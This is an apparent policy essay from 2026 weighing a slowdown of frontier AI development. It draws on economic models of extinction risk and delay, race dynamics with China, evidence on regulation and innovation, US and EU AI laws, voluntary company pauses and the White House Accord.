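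As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones uses a number, γ, to describe how quickly this happens. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should keep using the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

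In a second model, people take the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if AI brings only growth, and if it also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
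| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, and economists usually assume a higher value. At higher values, growth alone justifies little risk, and even unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more. The strongest argument for haste is that medical advances could lengthen lives, which would justify much more risk because extra years do not lose their value in the model as extra consumption does.

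But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. A person who would accept a 29% risk to avoid losing AI forever might not accept the same risk to avoid a two-year pause. Jones says that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added that possibility to the model, and after a coding error was corrected, a pause is the best choice in some versions.

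The same limitation affects Jones's most surprising result. If people discount the future very little and γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls to 3.1% without health benefits, but rises to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Countless future people would then live longer, and there would be more of them. They would lose almost none of this benefit if AI were delayed for a short time.

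### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom also begins with a choice between now and never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. By this standard, any risk below 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

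He then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. If p is the risk today, r the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
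|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly improves, delaying achieves too little.

Several of the shortest delays depend on an unrealistic death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. That would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today will die decades from now and would survive a wait of a few years. With the actual death rate of 0.75%, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 11 years, rather than eight months, for a 20% risk that falls by 10%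 a year. Eleven years is slightly too long, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages, but about ten years is much closer to the right answer than eight months.

The best delay also depends on other assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the year before it. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

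Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. So he recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then, if necessary, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also thinks extra time is most valuable when researchers have advanced models to study. If AGI is a year or two away, their advice is similar. If it is decades away, in Bostrom's model it is often better to go faster than today.

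The model counts only people alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. He also says it does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to lose from a delay.

### The race with China

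Trump's main argument is that a slowdown would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying that the United States is leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Sinha, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter".

The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the best American developer was about seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. At Epoch's usual rate of 15 points a year, that lead is almost 9 points. If American progress slowed to half that rate while Chinese progress continued unchanged, China would catch up in about 14 months. The United States would also lose its lead if it paused for two years.

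Milder measures would reduce the American lead by less. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait before using each new model in research would delay superintelligence by about four months, leaving the United States three months ahead. A 90-day wait would use up nearly the whole lead. Chinese companies might also slow down, because they learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from. The United States may also be further ahead than it appears from public models, because its companies are holding back stronger ones.

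Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips, tighter security and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the controls a failure and argued that they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The short gap fits his view, but it doesn't show how far behind China would be without the controls. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, Raghuram Rajan expects China to stay close unless the United States enforces the controls more effectively, including by restricting Chinese use of chips abroad.

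The value of the lead is also uncertain. Rajan thinks the first company with a fully self-improving model might stay ahead for only a month or two, partly because companies hire each other's staff. If progress accelerates sharply, though, even two months could mean a large difference in capability.

Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". That is unsurprising, because Amodei asked the United States to slow down while keeping China behind, and his essay described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Beijing's response is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an offer of equal limits. Later in September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step limits development, but both could help the two sides agree on how dangerous AI is.

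### When a race favors agreement

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each either race to superintelligence or pause. Each country's best choice depends on how far ahead it is, how much winning is worth, how certain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad losing control would be.

| Outcome | Behavior | Conditions |
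|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe more than losing |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to | Both prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing more than catastrophe, often because they are almost level |

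A simpler calculation shows what makes cheating on a joint pause attractive. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. If two equal rivals pause, each can expect 0.5. Suppose a country that secretly races wins nine times out of ten if all goes well, but causes a catastrophe with probability q. It can then expect

0.9 × (1 − q) − q × C

At a q of 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues derive from expert surveys, cheating is the better choice only if C is below about 1.8. A government that considers catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good should therefore keep to the agreement. At a q of 1%, cheating is the better choice for any C below 39. If second place were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the agreement would hold at a q of 15% as long as C exceeded 0.4.

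Governments have more reason to race when they think the danger is small and the prize goes to one winner. A president who calls the danger a hoax has little reason to stop, however bad extinction would be. Agreement becomes attractive when both sides see a serious danger and can accept second place. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether anyone can win makes a pause more attractive. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

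Fear of losing can make governments accept risks they would otherwise reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Racing can also lead to war. In a war game described in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

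Even countries that want an agreement need to be able to check that others are following it. Sinha points out that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because countries could not detect them from a distance. An AI agreement might similarly cover only very large training runs at first.

### Rules that protect the largest companies

When several AI leaders endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Sinha answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. If testing a new model for a license cost $50 million, Anthropic could cover it with less than seven hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would need half a year's.

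According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and persuaded him to stop a planned self-regulatory body by arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Nvidia's Huang had made a similar complaint in June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

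Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to frontier models. That would spare most start-ups, but not a company trying to become the fourth frontier laboratory. Who writes the rules also matters. Sinha notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which makes it hard to believe that the company controls the government.

Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, think it is dangerous for a few companies to control AI. In 2023 Yann LeCun warned of this outcome and accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to shape regulation to their own advantage. Huang argues that developers who want safe AI should work in the open. Outsiders can study an open model without its developer's permission, whereas they could not check METR's most important evidence about Anthropic. But users can also remove an open model's safeguards,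 and nobody can recall it after a mistake. The case for openness is therefore stronger for today's weaker models than for one that could help build a virus.

Self-interest can explain both support for a slowdown and opposition to it. Companies at the front may want rules that hold back competitors. Goertzel (2026) suggests in his title, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, that Amodei's slowdown was meant to fail. But Huang sells chips, Meta and SpaceXAI want to catch up, and Ravi Kumar S, who wrote *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) for TIME, heads Cognizant, which earns money by helping businesses adopt new technology. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* sensibly concludes that warnings from the industry should "inform public policy, not determine it", and the same applies to the industry's reassurances.

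The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of lawsuits already gives them a reason to build safe models. Lawsuits do punish some harm to outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but they come after the damage, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. They also don't deter companies from risking a disaster that would leave no one alive to sue.

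### Officials who could misuse their power

A government that can block a dangerous model can also block a rival's model, or one whose answers it dislikes. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control and push a country towards totalitarianism. If the rules exempted national security, AI work might move to the military, where the public would see less of it and a small group could use it to seize power.

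Officials could also manage a slowdown badly. They might demand paperwork that delays useful products without making anyone safer, or impose a pause so early that people refuse a later one when it matters. A temporary pause could become permanent if each new group of officials found reasons to extend it.

These dangers are good reasons to limit what officials may do. A law could require published test results before an agency blocks a model, let the company appeal to a court, and make any pause expire unless legislators renew it. Such limits would work less well in an emergency or when the evidence is secret. Leaving the decision to companies would not remove the danger, because a few executives would then hold the same power without answering to voters.

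## Whether regulation slows innovation

Regulation can slow innovation by taking money and staff away from research, or by keeping products off the market. It can also encourage innovation, for example by giving customers a reason to trust a new product. Economists have measured these effects in several industries, but none is much like frontier AI, where a handful of very large companies do most of the work, so the results may not fully apply to AI.

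### French companies near fifty employees

French companies must follow many extra labor rules once they have 50 employees. For example, they must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to measure the effect of the rules on patents at 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size but dips just below 50 employees, where firms have the most reason not to grow.

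The dip could have other causes, so Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms respond when foreign demand for their exports suddenly rises. Firms usually patent more, but those with 45 to 49 employees respond much less. The researchers calculate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only incremental patents fell. Firms willing to cross the threshold tended to aim for bigger inventions.

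We can learn little about AI from the dip itself. Several AI laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2025, and no sensible company would give up such growth to avoid publishing a safety plan. The comparison with a tax is more relevant, because a rule that takes part of the profit from each new product gives companies of any size less reason to develop one.

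Studies of other labor rules have found both increases and decreases in innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite research in which protection against dismissal increased innovation in US states. They also cite a study of multinational companies in which stronger job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, which is the opposite of what they found.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

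The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* adds that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps.

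Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, object that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale in 2018. Google Play lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law but lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, roughly as many as it had lost beforehand. Europe also provided less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be odd if a European law had caused a third of the apps to disappear.

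Their objection is strong for the apps that disappeared but weaker for the fall in new apps, although Google changed its review and search algorithms at about the same time. The law's benefits are also in dispute. According to NBER's summary, apps became less intrusive, but *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of nearly two million Android apps, found little change in how much they tracked their users. A few large companies also continued to dominate the tracking business.

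The GDPR applies to one-person developers as well as to Google, but the main frontier AI laws exempt small companies, so they are unlikely to cause a wave of closures like the one Janßen and colleagues report. Their dispute with Kollnig and Binns is still a useful warning for anyone who studies AI laws, because a few companies control the market and those companies' decisions can easily look like the effect of a new rule.

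### Drugs and medical devices

Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they sell it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it. But drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no such law at first. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated in 1978 that over the 1960s, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On those figures, the American rules explain perhaps a twofold drop, which is still a large effect.

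Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees and hire more staff with the money. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved in this period led to the loss of at most 56,000. An AI regulator with too few experts could likewise cause long delays without improving safety.

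Medical devices provide a cleaner test because the FDA sometimes relaxes the rules for one type of device but not others. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) estimates that this saves up to $50 million per new device. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) found that such changes led to more and better inventions, especially from small and inexperienced firms.

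The effect was largest when the FDA moved a type of device out of the strictest class. Patents then rose from 8 to 23 a year and new devices from 0.5 to 2.8, according to Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. Rogers reports no increase in severe injuries and other serious events, though Fiedler calls the safety results for these devices mixed and noisy.

These results are the most relevant to proposals that would let an agency block a frontier model. They suggest that advance approval can suppress a lot of innovation and that it hurts newcomers most. But the FDA relaxed its rules for devices it already understood well, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear. Rogers calls advance approval "compelling for high-risk, radical technologies", and a frontier model fits that description much better than a contact lens does.

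Lawsuits may have helped keep the devices safe. FDA approval in the strictest class protects a manufacturer from many claims by injured patients, and the manufacturer loses this protection when the device moves to a lower class. ProMarket suggests that losing this protection encourages companies to make safer products. This supports Amodei's demand that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from liability.

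### Rules that redirect research

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can encourage innovation. Their idea, now called the Porter hypothesis, has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, rules lead companies to invent ways to comply. In the strong version, these inventions are worth more to the companies than compliance costs them.

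The weak version has good support. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in 2016 that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents. Evidence for the strong version is much less consistent, as expected, since companies already have a reason to look for profitable inventions.

An AI law could redirect research in the same way, towards better monitoring or ways to see what happens inside a model. Anthropic's current delay suggests how large such a shift could be. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, many from teams that made its models more capable. Whether this reduces innovation depends on whether better safeguards count as innovation, and customers who want to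 leave agents unsupervised would probably say they do.

Safety rules can also enlarge a market. Early American airlines and aircraft makers asked for federal safety standards because passengers were afraid to fly, and Congress passed the first such law in 1926. In his June essay, Amodei uses today's aviation regulator as a model for AI. Air travel grew enormously under regulation, but aircraft also improved, and there is no unregulated version of the industry for comparison.

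### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act covers many uses of AI, but its rules for general-purpose models matter most to frontier developers. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The table also includes a federal proposal from June, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes.

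| Law or draft | Strictest duties apply to | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
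| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, hire independent auditors every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California has moved in a similar direction. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed having state-approved private organizations certify AI developers, and in autumn 2026 the state adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

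None of the state laws in the table requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Amodei explains that Anthropic first supported transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage.

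Reliable figures on what frontier developers spend on compliance are scarce, but a generous guess is a hundred full-time staff at $1 million each, or $100 million a year. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. A smaller company would need fewer people, but the number of reports and audits doesn't shrink in proportion to revenue. The state fines are also small for the largest companies. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, whereas 3% of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion.

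### Delayed products, departures and investment

The best-documented delays are in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU about five months after their American launch, and the company blamed the EU's competition rules. Neither delay came from the AI Act or stopped the companies from developing better models.

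Italy's data protection authority went further and forced ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days. It then recovered because ChatGPT was still available in other countries and many people found ways around the block.

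Some evidence suggests that regulation affects investment. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in 2021 that after the GDPR took effect, young technology companies in the EU closed fewer financing deals and raised less money than comparable American ones. Like the fall in new apps, this result concerns small companies that depend on outside investors.

Predictions that companies will leave have less support. In 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the prediction was never tested. Since SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and spending on data centers has risen sharply. This is only weak evidence that transparency rules are harmless, because the boom could easily hide a small effect.

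Much of the American argument is about the number of laws rather than their strictness. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" threatens to stifle innovation. At the time, only four states had passed laws setting AI rules across the private sector.

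*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a more specific complaint from Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies. He says that some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so, and that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. A real conflict of this kind would be a good reason for a national rule, but his example concerns online safety, not the development of frontier models.

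Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, answers that there is "no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply" with existing laws (*The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, 2025). He is an advocate too, and companies that can comply may still face costs. Colorado's broad 2024 AI law might have provided better evidence, but it never took effect because the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026.

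### What company slowdowns have cost

AI companies have slowed some of their own work, which gives a rough idea of how much a legally required delay would set back progress. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. The table shows how much progress would be lost during each delay if models stopped improving entirely.

| Slowdown | Length | Points at 14 a year |
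|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7 |

At Anthropic's faster pace, six weeks might be worth 3 or 4 points. The true loss is probably smaller in every case because other research continued. Anthropic is still running smaller experiments during the pretraining delay, and its staff could use Mythos while the company held it back.

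OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most capable models again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that researchers had raised safety concerns. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available in November.

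It is hard to say whether rivals gained from OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI's disappointing revenue in November has other likely causes, such as the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last one leads an independent ranking of coding agents. Google had surely started work on those models well before the pause, so their timing is poor evidence that the pause helped Google.

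Anthropic's six-week delay has not ended, and any effect will appear only when its next model would otherwise have come out. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original start date, and that Anthropic's current products came out as usual. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. Its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay publicly, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

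An older case shows more clearly that a rival can benefit. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but kept testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But the loss was not permanent. When Anthropic went public four years later, its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

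The public lost very little, since it got a similar chatbot from OpenAI. If a law delayed every developer, no company would lose customers to a less cautious competitor, but customers could not get a better model elsewhere. Judging such a law by voluntary slowdowns would therefore overestimate the harm to each company and underestimate the harm to the public.

### Whether accidents bring harsher rules

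Like Rao's essay, The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that a disaster could make regulators overreact and slow AI down more than caution would. The American drug law of 1962 supports this view. It followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, yet American companies still faced the stricter law. Similarly, a disaster caused by one careless AI developer could lead to stricter rules for careful developers too.

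American nuclear power, the usual example, is weaker evidence that regulation slows innovation than it seems. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, regulators tightened the rules and utilities had to change plants already under construction. But orders for new reactors had collapsed several years earlier as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Utilities eventually cancelled nearly all the reactors they had ordered after 1973.

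Germany's reaction to the 2011 Fukushima accident is better evidence. Within months, Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors and set a deadline for closing the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from coal plants killed more people. But China stopped approving new reactors for only about a year and a half and then continued to build them. So an accident can lead to a harsh reaction, but how harsh depends on politics.

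Caution takes time, but it might save more time by preventing a disaster that would halt AI development. If the backlash to a disaster would halt development for five years, a six-week delay saves time on average when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 2.3 percentage points. If the backlash would last only a year, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 11.5 points. Six weeks of extra security work might not achieve either reduction. The possibility of a backlash is therefore a good argument for precautions that take little time, but it can justify a long delay only if the delay makes AI much safer.

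AI has not yet had a disaster on that scale, and Washington's response to smaller scares has been inconsistent. After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos, the White House considered requiring developers to get clearance before releasing some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to an FDA review. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme instead. After the attack on Hugging Face and several similar incidents, he supported letting the industry police itself.

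### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord creates no legal duties (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board will oversee them.

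Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different quality. The signatories plan to agree on standards at regular meetings, which exposes them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies would run much less risk of such suits if a law required them to slow down than if they agreed to do so among themselves.

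The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. On 4 October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### State laws and the next Congress

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad ban on state AI rules. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by May 2026 agencies had not carried out several parts of the order.

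The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, written by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The later bill would bar new state duties for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants to let states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones.

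A federal law that set only a minimum standard would protect people better but would do less for companies that want a single rulebook. A developer might still have to meet several stricter state standards, though it could follow the strictest rules everywhere as long as they didn't conflict. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum, which suggests that at least one large developer does not see stricter state rules as a serious obstacle.

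Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models.

The Democrats will still need Republican support. They are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster. To override a veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some of that support may exist, since a new AI safety caucus in the House has members from both parties.

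States can act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.
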